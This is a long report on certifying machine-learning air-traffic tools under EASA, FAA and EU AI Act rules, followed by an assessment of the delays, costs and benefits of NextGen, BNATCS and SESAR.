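Suppose a supervisor uses the network to decide whether to open a second sector an hour from now. Developers would first write down the operational design domain, EASA's term for where and when the model is meant to work. Here it might cover one sector as currently drawn, flight plan data no more than five minutes old, and weather that includes thunderstorms across either of the two main routes past the sector. EASA also advises authorities to ask what a system should *not* be used for. A supervisor might, for example, apply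 the forecast to a neighbouring sector for which the developers never tested the model.

The performance requirement should fit the decision the forecast supports. A typical sector is full at about 16 aircraft, so a forecast that is too low on a busy afternoon does more harm than one that is too high on a quiet morning. For example, the requirement could be that the forecast made an hour earlier is more than two aircraft too low in at most 1% of the quarter-hours when the sector reaches 15 or more aircraft. A model that always forecast 30 aircraft would meet this requirement, so developers also need a limit on false alarms.

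EASA expects evidence about how developers selected, labelled and protected their data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. Traffic records complicate this because they show what happened after people reacted to earlier forecasts. If the old tool predicted 20 aircraft and managers held five on the ground, the records show 15. A model trained on those records learns to predict 15 in similar conditions. To correct this, developers have to record the restrictions and estimate how many aircraft would have come without them.

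The inputs must also be limited to data that would have been available to the system at the time. Airlines often change flight plans in the last hour, so training on the final versions gives the model information it won't have in service, and its test scores will be too high.

Developers then split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they do not use until the end. Traffic data should be split by whole days. The quarter-hours starting at 14:00 and 14:15 contain many of the same aircraft, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would make the test far too easy.

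### Training and testing the model

During training, developers record the type of model, its settings, the software version and the data used, so that someone else can repeat the work. They can also train the model several times on slightly different selections of days. If two versions have similar average errors but one forecasts 11 aircraft for an afternoon and the other forecasts 17 for the same afternoon, the model is unstable, even though the averages don't show it. Once the developers have chosen a version, they freeze its learned parameters.

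Accuracy on the held-back test set shows how well the model generalises to data it has not seen. Developers also test robustness by making small changes to the input, such as delaying every departure by two minutes or removing one flight plan. If removing one flight cuts the forecast from 15 aircraft to 9, the model fails the robustness test, however high its average score. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to measure both properties and to judge whether a dataset is complete.

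By the formula in the previous section, it takes about 300 busy quarter-hours with no large underestimates, or about 470 with one, to show with 95% confidence that large underestimates happen in fewer than 1% of busy quarter-hours. If the sector is busy for two hours a day, or eight quarter-hours, collecting 300 would take 38 days.

That figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that the quarter-hours are independent, and one bad wind forecast can spoil all eight in a day. If developers counted each day as one trial to be cautious, they would need 300 busy days. That is still manageable, whereas testing for the rarest failures would take thousands of years. The requirement can be modest because one bad traffic forecast does limited harm.

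### After installation

The model in the control centre may differ from the one the developers trained. Engineers often round its numbers to make it run faster, and they connect it to live data instead of stored files. EASA therefore wants developers to verify the installed model as well. For example, the training records might use universal time while the live feed uses local time. The code would run correctly and the stored test set would still give good results, but after the clocks change the model would predict the morning peak an hour early or late. Running the model alongside the old tool for a period, without showing supervisors the model's forecasts, should reveal such an error.

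Monitoring continues as long as the model is in use, because traffic changes. When an airline opens a new base or the provider redraws a route, the patterns in the old data no longer hold. EASA lists this "data drift" among the things authorities should ask about, along with cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

Comparing forecasts with actual traffic reveals drift, but not immediately. With eight busy quarter-hours a day, a model that just meets the 1% requirement makes an average of 0.8 large underestimates in ten days. If its true rate rises to 5%, the average rises to four. An alarm set at four would go off in about one ten-day period in 100 while the model still just meets the requirement, but it would miss the deterioration in more than 40% of ten-day periods at the 5% rate. A lower threshold would detect the deterioration sooner but cause more false alarms.

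### A storm outside the training data

In the developers' two years of records, thunderstorms blocked the northern route past the sector on many days and the southern route on many others, but never both at once. One afternoon after the model enters service, storms block both routes. Flights from each side divert through the sector, and 19 aircraft arrive instead of the 12 the model forecast. In Welch and colleagues' workload model, 19 aircraft take up nearly all of a controller's time.

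An average would hide this failure. If the model is wrong by one aircraft on 364 days of the year and by seven on the other day, its average daily error is 1.02 aircraft, compared with 1.00 if it were wrong by one every day. Developers should therefore report results separately for each kind of condition.

Whether the case falls within the permitted conditions depends on what the developers wrote. If they wrote "thunderstorms", the afternoon was within the conditions and the data requirements failed to cover it. If they wrote "storms that block one route", the supervisor should not have been relying on the forecast. Either way, a person has to think of the combination in advance. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, more than the roughly 730 days in two years.

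The same difficulty affects software that checks whether the inputs are familiar. It has to check them in combination, because the training data included each route being blocked and a check on each input separately would find nothing wrong. If the check works, the screen marks the forecast as untested for these conditions and the supervisor uses the conventional count instead. That count would also be too low, since many flight plans still show the old routes, but the warning gives the supervisor a reason to open the second sector early.

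Developers could add simulated afternoons with both routes blocked. That helps only if the simulator sends the diverted flights where real dispatchers and controllers would.

### Explanation, human factors and ethics

EASA asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Developers and accident investigators need records of what the model received and produced. A list of the network's 3,651 numbers would account completely for the forecast, but a supervisor couldn't use it. The supervisor needs a much shorter explanation, such as "19 expected, six of them diverting around storms", with a warning when conditions are unfamiliar.

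The human factors evidence concerns whether people can do what the design assumes. It covers training, alerts, overrides and recovery from failure. If calling in a second team takes 40 minutes, a warning 20 minutes before the peak comes too late, and the supervisor's only useful option is to restrict traffic. Developers would find this problem by testing the whole system with supervisors, but not by measuring the model's accuracy.

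EASA's ethical themes include fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. For example, a traffic model could predict large airlines' flights well because its training data includes thousands of them, and predict a small operator's flights badly. If managers delay the flights that look least predictable, the small operator will face more delays because the model had less data on its flights. In its concept paper, EASA also asks developers to consider whether users will lose skills.

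About two-thirds of the aviation professionals who answered an EASA survey had reservations and rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included privacy, liability and the limits of AI's performance.

### What is guidance and what is law

Very little of this is binding yet. EASA published its AI Roadmap 2.0, a work plan, in May 2023 and the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024. EASA said the first issue was meant to show applicants its "possible expectations". The third issue, still a draft, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and EASA says it is the last concept paper planned under the roadmap.

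EASA began rulemaking in earnest on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers EASA's AI levels 1 and 2, which include tools that advise people and tools that act under their supervision. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

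A second proposal is meant to write these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned date, but EASA had not yet published it by September. This second proposal matters more for air traffic management because EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on providers, ground equipment and controller licensing among those affected.

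Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It applies to aircraft and to air traffic systems. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sets narrow limits for the first edition:

- The model must learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service.
- Developers may use the standard only up to AL3 or its equivalents. If the hazard assessment calls for AL2 or AL1, they cannot use it.
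- Human factors and information security are left to other documents.

The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a report on reinforcement learning. The standard will be voluntary, though regulators can accept it as one way to meet their rules.

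| Text | Latest known status in 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 | Published May 2023 | No, a work plan |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No, guidance |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's response to comments in September 2026 | No, a proposal |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Signed July 2024 | No, principles and plans |
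| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 | No, a voluntary standard |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; amended July 2026 | Yes, but it reaches air traffic systems mainly through aviation law |

A provider that installs a machine-learning tool today must still meet the existing rules. In Europe, it must assess the change under Regulation 2017/373, as it would for any other software, but there is no agreed list of evidence that the regulator will accept for the trained part.

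### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic control

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to air traffic systems. Instead, Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law.

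Under the amended law, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules about AI that serves as a safety component. Article 108 inserted this duty into the articles on airworthiness, on unmanned aircraft, and on air traffic service providers and their equipment (Articles 43 and 47). The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A tool that tells controllers how to separate two aircraft almost certainly qualifies. Whether the sector forecast qualifies is less clear, because controllers can still slow or hold aircraft when it is wrong.

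A duty to take requirements "into account" is weaker than a duty to apply them. The Commission must consider the requirements and adapt them to aviation, and aviation authorities still check compliance under their own procedures. Developers will therefore encounter the requirements through EASA's specifications and later changes to aviation rules, once these exist.

The 2026 amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the same route to other areas of aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds the paragraph to seven articles of the aviation law, including Article 27 on aircrew training and Article 31 on air operations. Air traffic equipment and providers were already covered, so the amendment doesn't change the route for a conflict tool. The regulation dates from 8 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that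 it was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

Other parts of the package are not aviation changes, though they are easily mistaken for them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a new way to limit the AI Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements, and an exemption for machinery. It names sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts for the first measure. Aviation did not need such a measure because its own law was already the main route for regulating AI in the sector.

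Some of the Act does apply directly, including to air traffic providers as employers. It bans most software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes AI as high-risk if it monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour. The CODA prototype estimated controllers' stress and fatigue and moved flights to an AI assistant accordingly. A provider that wanted to use a similar system would have to check it against both provisions, whatever aviation law required.

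### How the FAA and EASA differ

The European and American approaches differ most in scope. EASA intends one framework to cover aircraft, air traffic management and other parts of aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap covers aircraft and related systems in flight, and it explicitly excludes AI meant to make better use of airspace, so it does not cover SMART. American air traffic software must still go through the FAA's safety management process, but the roadmap adds no steps specific to machine learning to that process.

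The agencies also differ over how much to settle in advance. EASA wrote general guidance first and is now turning it into specifications. The FAA prefers to agree on the required evidence project by project, starting with low-risk functions, and to write general guidance from that experience. It planned draft policies for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. The FAA's approach avoids fixing rules for technology nobody has certified before, but a company knows less at the start about what it will have to show.

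The two agencies have since agreed to coordinate more closely. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that their leaders will regularly review work on certification, flight deck automation and data sharing. This agreement also concerns aircraft.

The FAA and EASA differ in principle over responsibility. EASA writes about "human-AI teaming", whereas the FAA treats AI as a tool and avoids describing it in human terms. The FAA holds that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves to the system's designer. If software sent an aircraft on a bad turn, the FAA's principle would point to the designer, and EASA's 2024 guidance to the supervising controller. The FAA wrote its principle for aircraft, however, so it does not settle who would be responsible for the turn in an American control centre.

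The FAA and EASA take similar positions on models that keep learning in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. Developers can test learned AI before use and must test each new version. With learning AI, nobody can approve every version, so the evidence has to cover the learning process. The FAA gives learning AI low priority and expected in 2024 that it would remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The draft third issue of that guidance adds reinforcement learning, but this does not by itself extend it to models that keep learning in service, since a program can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed.

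The sector forecast shows why both are cautious. If managers kept restricting traffic to 15 aircraft after correct forecasts of 20, a model that learned from each day's results would gradually lower its forecast to 15, for the same reason that old traffic records mislead it in training. Each update would reduce the measured error, but the managers would eventually see no need for a restriction, and 20 aircraft would arrive.

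Regular retraining by engineers is safer but slow. A centre that wanted fresh test data for every version would need at least 38 days to collect it, so it could not properly test a new version every month.

### Too heavy for advice, too weak for control

Providers could reasonably object that the extra evidence is out of proportion for a tool that only advises. EASA's 2024 guidance runs to 283 pages, while a hand-written forecasting rule with larger errors would need none of the extra evidence. If the present tool badly underestimated traffic in 4% of busy quarter-hours and the new model did so in 2%, a limit of 1% would keep the worse tool in service.

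Both regulators reply that the effort should match the risk. EASA says that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no special qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption is less useful for forecasts. A controller can confirm that a proposed turn keeps two aircraft apart, but a supervisor cannot verify a traffic forecast without making another one, and the actual traffic is known only when it is too late to act. A better approach for forecasts is to base the requirement on the existing tool's performance, including in bad weather, and tighten it later.

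The opposite objection is that learning assurance is too weak for the automation Europe plans. Although it can show that a model meets a 1% requirement within stated conditions, it cannot show that software which sends instructions to aircraft will make a dangerous error less than once in 10 million hours. The FAA considers the hardest problem is showing that a trained model does nothing harmful outside its intended task. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical uses might be possible in three to five years with focused research.

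The draft industry standard goes only as far as AL3, and NPA 2025-07 only as far as level 2. Engineers can also put the model inside conventional software that checks its output. If the model proposes turning aircraft A right by 5 degrees, a few lines of arithmetic can calculate how far A will pass from aircraft B. The software would allow the turn if the distance were 6.4 miles and block it if the distance were below 5 miles. Engineers can then develop the checker to a high assurance level and accept a lower level for the model.

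The FAA plans to study this arrangement and asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. The likely answer is that a checker can recognise a safe turn without being able to find a good one. But it catches only the dangers its designers included. In the earlier example, the software had no data on the storm to A's right, so the checker would have approved the turn. A more complete guarantee would require the checker to have data on the storm, the pilots' intentions and the neighbouring traffic, along with evidence that those data were right. Neither regulator has yet adopted a method for producing that evidence for the Master Plan's level 4, where no controller sees the turn before the crew receive it.

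## What NextGen delivered and what replaced it

NextGen's main systems were conventional software and hardware, and many arrived years late. Machine learning had little to do with the delays. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to put every key NextGen programme into operation and close the NextGen office by the end of 2025. The FAA closed the office on time, but its final report lists work that runs to 2035.

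### What entered service

The FAA had claimed that "all major NextGen systems will be in place by 2025", according to AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024). Whether they were depends on what "in place" means. The FAA gives a function "initial operational availability" status once it works at a first site, and "complete" status only when it has met all its success criteria. At the end of 2025, the scheduler in TFDM, the airport surface system, had initial operational availability and was due to be complete in 2029.

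| Programme | In service by the end of 2025 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| ERAM, the en route computer system | All 20 centres since 2015; second set of enhancements finished in 2025 | Replacement, with no date |
| ADS-B | National ground network; transmitters compulsory since 2020 | Wider use of receivers in the cockpit |
| Data Comm | 65 airports, starting in 2016, and all 20 centres | "Full services" in 2027; scope of later functions to be settled in late 2029 |
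| Satellite-based routes | Almost 10,000 procedures by 2022 | Ground-based backup: 2030 en route, 2031–2035 around airports |
| TBFM, which meters arrivals | All 20 centres | Renewal of hardware and software |
| TFDM | Full version approved at Charlotte; first use at three more airports | 49 airports by 2029, down from 89 |
| TFMS, for national flow management | Nationwide | Replacement, planned in 2024 for 2031 |
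| Weather | New displays at 21 en route centres and 45 approach control facilities | Full weather data service, due in 2026 |

Some of NextGen's most complete results needed little new software. Between 2012 and 2022 the FAA revised its standards for parallel runways so that airports can use them together more often when cloud or fog rules out visual approaches. Airlines could benefit from this change without waiting for a national computer system.

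The FAA finished Data Comm's tower service more than two years early, but then missed its September 2021 date for the en route service. GAO found in 2023 that eight of the 20 centres still lacked the en route service that August.

NextGen's largest goal was to move to trajectory-based operations. The FAA built many of the parts, including ADS-B, data link and metering, but its final NextGen report still describes the move as a "future-facing" initiative.

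### Why it took so long

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, has published 50 reports on NextGen and related programmes since 2006 and made more than 200 recommendations. One of them, *Addressing Underlying Causes for NextGen Delays Will Require Sustained FAA Leadership* (DOT OIG, 2014), examined the causes of the delays eleven years before the programme ended. GAO examined many of the same issues. Krause (2025), in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony to a House subcommittee, lists as causes complex software, unanticipated requirements, too little involvement of the people affected, and outside events such as government shutdowns.

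ERAM ran nearly four years late and more than $400 million over budget, according to DOT OIG (2016). To limit such risks, the FAA began dividing large purchases into segments, so that it could approve and pay for one part before committing to the next. But in 2024 GAO found that the FAA's oversight council wasn't ensuring that projects followed this approach. The FAA has since corrected this.

The FAA was also slow to set baselines, the cost, schedule and performance targets that overseers hold a project to. It oversees projects lightly until they have one. For 11 air traffic control projects that GAO examined, the FAA took an average of four years and seven months to set a baseline. The slowest took six years and eight months, and some manufacturers would stop selling a computer model sooner than that.

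Congress often funded the FAA through temporary budgets, and automatic spending cuts and government shutdowns made the agency reschedule many NextGen milestones. One industry group told GAO that the FAA's budget requests had not kept pace with the cost of labour and materials. Delays in one NextGen system then delayed others, because the systems depend on each other. If a new function needs four parts and each has an 80% chance of being on time, all four will be on time only about 41% of the time.

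The pandemic explains much of the delay after 2020. Travel and building restrictions held up testing, and controllers could not train on new systems. The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the poor management. FAA officials blamed it for their failure to update NextGen's lifetime cost estimate, but they had last updated the estimate in 2017, about three years before the pandemic began.

Staffing made it harder both to introduce new systems and to maintain old ones. Controllers had to take time to train on the new systems, and many of the technicians who understood the old ones were retiring. The longer a replacement was delayed, the more money and expertise the FAA had to devote to equipment it wanted to remove.

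As with data link, airlines were slow to buy equipment partly because of the FAA's delays, and their slow purchases contributed to those delays. DOT OIG also criticised the agency for unrealistic plans and for failing to identify clear benefits for users, shortcomings that gave airlines less reason to buy.

The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit body that advises American government agencies, was due to deliver a separate review of NextGen by October 2026.

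### What the 16% measures

DOT OIG's *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews*, a memo issued on 29 September 2025, concludes that the FAA had achieved about 16% of NextGen's total expected benefits by December 2024. This is the best-known figure about NextGen's results. It measures the value of benefits such as more efficient traffic management, shorter delays and lower operating costs for airlines, not the share of equipment the FAA had installed.

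The 16% appears to be a share of the benefits now forecast by 2040, although FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* presents it as a share of those expected by 2025. The blog Just A Car Guy (2025), summarising the memo, gives about $10 billion of benefits realised in the first 20 years, an original promise of $213 billion by 2025, and a current forecast of $36 billion to $63 billion by 2040. The $10 billion is about 16% of the top of the current forecast, compared with 28% of the bottom and 5% of the original promise. A personal blog is a weak source for the first two amounts, but trade press reports of the memo give the same current forecast.

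| Forecast | Benefits expected | Share achieved with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by 2025 | $213 billion | 5% |
| Current, by 2040, high end | $63 billion | 16% |
| Current, by 2040, low end | $36 billion | 28% |

So the 16% almost certainly compares benefits up to the end of 2024 with the high end of a reduced forecast that runs to 2040. Critics who treat it as the share of the original promise overstate what NextGen delivered, since that share was closer to 5%. It is also too harsh to count the other 84% as lost, because the FAA still expects to gain it by 2040.

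That expectation is demanding, because NextGen took 20 years to produce its first $10 billion in benefits, an average of $0.5 billion a year. To reach the low end of the forecast, it would have to produce $26 billion in the 16 years from 2025, or about $1.6 billion a year. The high end would require $3.3 billion a year. For comparison, the joint study of en route data link put the value of sending reroutes by text at no more than $32 million a year. Benefits should rise as more aircraft carry the equipment and the remaining functions arrive, but they would have to rise to between three and seven times the average so far.

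Slow traffic growth may also partly explain the fall from the original forecast. In 2004, planners wanted room for up to three times as many flights by 2025, but extra capacity saves little if it isn't needed. In 2026, the FAA expected passenger travel to grow by 2.4% a year. At that rate, it would take about 46 years to triple.

### Two different costs

Headlines often put NextGen's cost at $36 billion, an estimate of what the government and the airlines would spend together. The FAA had invested just over $14 billion by the end of fiscal year 2022 and more than $15 billion by the end of 2024. The rest of the estimate includes both airlines' spending on avionics and work the FAA had still to pay for, so subtracting $15 billion from $36 billion does not give the airlines' spending.

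NextGen's estimated return depends on which of the two costs is used. Gilbert's *DOT OIG Report Highlights FAA’s Hits and Misses on NextGen ATC Upgrade* reports that the FAA maintains NextGen will return $36 billion to $63 billion by 2040 for "the $15 billion spent so far". This comparison counts all the benefits, including those to airlines, but only part of the cost. Using the joint cost estimate of $36 billion, NextGen would break even at the low end of the forecast and gain $27 billion at the high end. Neither comparison accounts for the long delay between the spending and the benefits, which makes the return smaller.

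### The FAA's own estimate

The FAA's final report includes a higher "Scientific Estimate", which suggests that NextGen's efficiency benefits from 2008 to 2025 were probably "on the order of tens of billions of dollars". The estimate covers benefits that the agency had not previously quantified, and is meant to count what the systems achieve together as well as separately. For example, a better arrival-time prediction from one system is worth more if another system can send it to the airline.

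Much of the result comes from the method's assumption that benefits grow slowly at first, speed up as equipment spreads, level off during the pandemic and then grow again, a plausible pattern that nobody measured. The estimate also has a separate category for innovation by outside companies, and some of that innovation might have happened without NextGen. The FAA acknowledges that the values are illustrative and not an official finding on costs and benefits.

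"Tens of billions" could mean 20 billion or 90 billion, so the estimate is too vague to compare closely with DOT OIG's finding. The measured benefits, based on delays and fuel, are a more reliable guide to what users have gained, though they omit safety improvements, which are real but hard to value in money.

### Why the next programme started with the wiring

While the FAA added new functions, much of the equipment that supported them grew old. On 11 January 2023 the system that sends pilots urgent notices failed, and the FAA stopped departures for about two hours. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights. The agency then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. Forty of those 105 had been in use for more than 30 years, and six for more than 60. Of the 17 systems that most concerned GAO, 13 would not have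 replacements for at least six years and four had no funded replacement.

In May 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a programme called the Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS). It starts with the equipment, whereas NextGen's planners started with a new way of managing flights and then worked out what equipment it needed. According to GAO's audit *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), published on 14 September, the first phase covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems and is due to finish in December 2028. The FAA plans to replace its voice radios nine years earlier than it had intended.

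The second phase would develop new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic. It includes a common automation platform that would replace both ERAM in the en route centres and the separate software that approach control uses. The FAA expects the second phase to cost about $10.2 billion, excluding buildings, and has not set a date to start or finish it.

### What BNATCS will cost

In July 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion of the $31.5 billion that the government had estimated the whole plan would cost, leaving $19 billion unfunded. *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions* (Williams, 2026) reports that officials were seeking $30 billion for modernisation in September 2026. That figure is close to the cost of the whole plan, so it probably includes money Congress had already approved.

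Even the first phase is not fully funded, according to *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms* (Shepardson, 2026). Of the $10.6 billion it will cost, $9 billion comes from the sum Congress provided and $1 billion from the FAA's annual budget, leaving a gap of $574 million. Most of the pressure on the budget comes from telecommunications, whose cost has risen from $4.75 billion to $5.91 billion, an increase about twice the size of the gap.

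The final cost could be higher. The FAA gave GAO rough estimates for each part of the first phase but could not supply the analysis behind them. The estimates leave out the government's own costs and most of the cost of running the new equipment. Officials stopped updating NextGen's lifetime cost estimate, and BNATCS still had no lifetime estimate that GAO considered reliable more than a year after Congress funded it.

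### Eleven thousand schedules

The FAA has 11,389 separate project schedules for the first phase, but no master schedule connecting them. For example, a control tower might be due to get new fibre-optic cable in March, a new voice switch in April and a new radar display in May. If the cable is two months late, a master schedule would show that the switch has to wait and that three crews may now arrive in the same month. With separate schedules, the tower's controllers may be the first to discover the conflict. GAO found that the FAA was already scheduling several installations at the same sites, generally without arranging them to limit disruption.

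The voice switches are the riskiest part. They connect controllers' headsets to radios and telephone lines, so a tower has to run the old switch alongside the new one until the new one works. Walsh (2026) reports in *New Maryland Plant To Build Equipment For FAA's Air Traffic Control Overhaul* that the FAA opened a plant in Maryland in August 2026 to make digital switches.

The FAA told GAO that the work "remains largely on plan", with more than 95% of tasks on track. Even then, as many as 570 could be off track if the tasks correspond to the 11,389 schedules, and without a master schedule it is hard to know which of them will delay others. GAO warned that the FAA is "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty". The Department of Transportation agreed only in part with GAO's two recommendations, to produce a reliable lifetime cost estimate and a master schedule.

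Peraton, which the Department of Transportation chose as integrator in December 2025 under a $1.5 billion contract, is supposed to connect the work. By August 2026 officials were reportedly thinking of reducing its role. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*, relays an unnamed person's claim to Politico that Peraton had "basically not done any work". The same person said the FAA had made it hard for the company to work with agency staff. The FAA and Peraton both denied there was a problem, and the FAA had issued no formal warning. The anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but the lack of a master schedule suggests that nobody was yet doing the integrator's central task.

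### Progress by late 2026

The fibre-optic work is furthest along. By May 2026, about a year after the programme was announced, the FAA reported that it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines, or about 210 a month. It would need to replace only about 85 a month to finish the rest by the end of 2028, though progress could be slower than the average suggests if the FAA did the easy lines first.

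Radar is much further behind. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that installations are 1.6% complete, or about 10 units if the percentage refers to the more than 600 on order. Supply problems, tariffs and damaged units have delayed completion to September 2028. Even with two full years left, the FAA would have to install about 25 units a month to meet that date, and another four-month delay would push completion past the end of 2028. Separately, three airports have received new radars for tracking aircraft on the ground, according to Aviation Week's *Three Airports Receive New Surface Radars, FAA Says*.

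Other equipment is older still. Phillips (2026) reports in *FAA to finally phase out floppy disks from air traffic control systems* that in November the FAA started replacing the floppy disks that hold weather and other information at hundreds of facilities, and that the work will take until 2028.

Two failures in the autumn of 2026 showed why telecommunications receives more than half of the first phase's funding. The first came on the day SMART launched, when the circuit serving the Philadelphia approach control facility blew. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive* that builders on an unrelated project had already cut the backup, a fibre-optic line in New Jersey. Replacing copper with fibre would not have prevented this, but a second line along a different route might have.

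On 13 November another telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country. The FAA said its old equipment had become unstable when the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026). Until the first phase is finished, each new connection has to run alongside equipment that it may destabilize.

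### What happens to NextGen's systems

The office that replaced the NextGen office inherited its infrastructure, and BNATCS builds on much of it. ADS-B, Data Comm, SWIM and the satellite-based routes stay in use. According to DOT OIG, the plan also speeds up several unfinished NextGen programmes to finish them by 2028. That could deliver some of the delayed benefits sooner, though airlines would still have to equip their aircraft.

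FMDS and the common automation platform will eventually replace two of NextGen's central systems, TFMS and ERAM respectively, but ERAM's replacement comes only in the second phase. ERAM's conflict probe will therefore remain the main en route planning tool well after the new cables and radars are in place. Any large increase in automation at controllers' desks has to wait for that phase, which has no start date and is not fully funded.

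## What SESAR has put into service

The FAA can choose a new system, buy it and install it in every American centre. In Europe, publicly funded researchers develop a new function, which dozens of providers, airports and airlines then have to adopt, each with its own budget and equipment. Jan-Christoph Oetjen, a member of the European Parliament, said at the launch of the 2025 Master Plan that Europeans were very good at developing solutions "but not so good at putting them into service", according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking (2025).

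### From a research result to a working system

A new function usually goes through these steps:

1. Researchers develop the idea in projects that the Joint Undertaking manages.
2. If tests in realistic conditions take it to readiness level 6, it becomes a "SESAR Solution", ready for industry to build. The programme had delivered 139 solutions by February 2026, according to Nunez (2026), in *Intro to European TBO roadmap*.
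3. Standards bodies write specifications, manufacturers build products, and regulators approve them where the law requires it.
4. If a solution works only when many organisations adopt it together, the European Commission can put it in a common project, a regulation that makes it compulsory by a set date.
5. The EU can pay part of the cost, mainly through its infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility.
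6. Each provider, airport or airline buys the equipment, installs it and trains its staff.

Providers can choose whether to adopt a solution unless a regulation requires it. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, bringing an idea to readiness level 6 has taken 7 to 10 years, and finishing deployment has taken at least another 10 to 15. The 2025 plan aims to cut this to an average of 5 years and a maximum of 10.

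The Extended Projected Profile, the aircraft's forecast of its own path, shows how long this can take. In May 2013 the Joint Undertaking proposed a first set of compulsory functions, including sharing this forecast, and in June 2014 the Commission turned the proposal into the Pilot Common Project. It replaced the pilot with Common Project One in February 2021. By then five of the six functions were ready to install, but trajectory sharing was not. EASA explains that the new regulation therefore required confirmation by 31 December 2023 that industry was ready.

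Trajectory sharing passed that check. According to the SESAR Deployment Manager's *CP1 and SESAR Deployment Programme*, the 2024 update added the newly published technical specifications and guidance. Control centres have until 31 December 2027 to start sharing trajectory forecasts, the same day Europe's equipment rule for new aircraft takes effect. But in June 2024, the SESAR Deployment Manager (2024) expected providers to finish only a third of the outstanding work by then.

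A forecast can improve conflict alerts only if the conflict tools use it. Providers have until 2035, 22 years after the original proposal, to install tools that do.

### Common Project One

Regulation 2021/116 divides its six functions into 20 parts with separate target dates. The final deadline for all of them is 31 December 2027.

| Function | Main requirement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Start sequencing aircraft 180 nautical miles from the 20 busiest EU airports | Complete at 7 airports in the 2024 monitoring round |
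| Airports | Share each airport's operating plan with the network | Extended plans still a priority in 2024 |
| Airspace | Let airlines plan direct routes instead of following fixed ones | First stage complete by the end of 2023; cross-border stage due by the end of 2025 |
| Network | Adjust traffic flows at short notice and share one rolling plan | Both complete by the end of 2023; links to airport plans still to come |
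| Shared data (SWIM) | Exchange flight, weather and airspace data in standard formats | Due by the end of 2025; many providers expected to be late |
| Trajectory sharing | Send the aircraft's forecast to control centres | Due by the end of 2027; a third of the work expected by then |

The finished functions mostly concern airspace and traffic flow, while the late ones tend to require separate organisations to connect their systems. For example, an airport can install an arrival manager, but it can't slow aircraft 180 miles away until the centres controlling them can receive its requests. The SESAR Deployment Manager (2025) advises connecting the centres with the most affected traffic first.

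Providers and the other organisations had completed 31% of the required work by the end of 2022 and 42% a year later. *Accelerating the modernisation of European airspace*, by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation providers, puts the share at 46% in 2025. At the 2023 pace of 11 percentage points a year, the remaining 54% would take about five years, until around 2030.

In November 2026 the SESAR Deployment Manager reported that 343 of 359 modernisation projects, or 96%, were in operation. This counts only projects that somebody has started, while the 46% is a share of everything the regulation requires. A provider that has not begun its data-sharing work therefore lowers only the 46%. The count was already 343 in early 2026, according to CANSO's *Keeping European skies competitive*, so it had not risen for most of the year.

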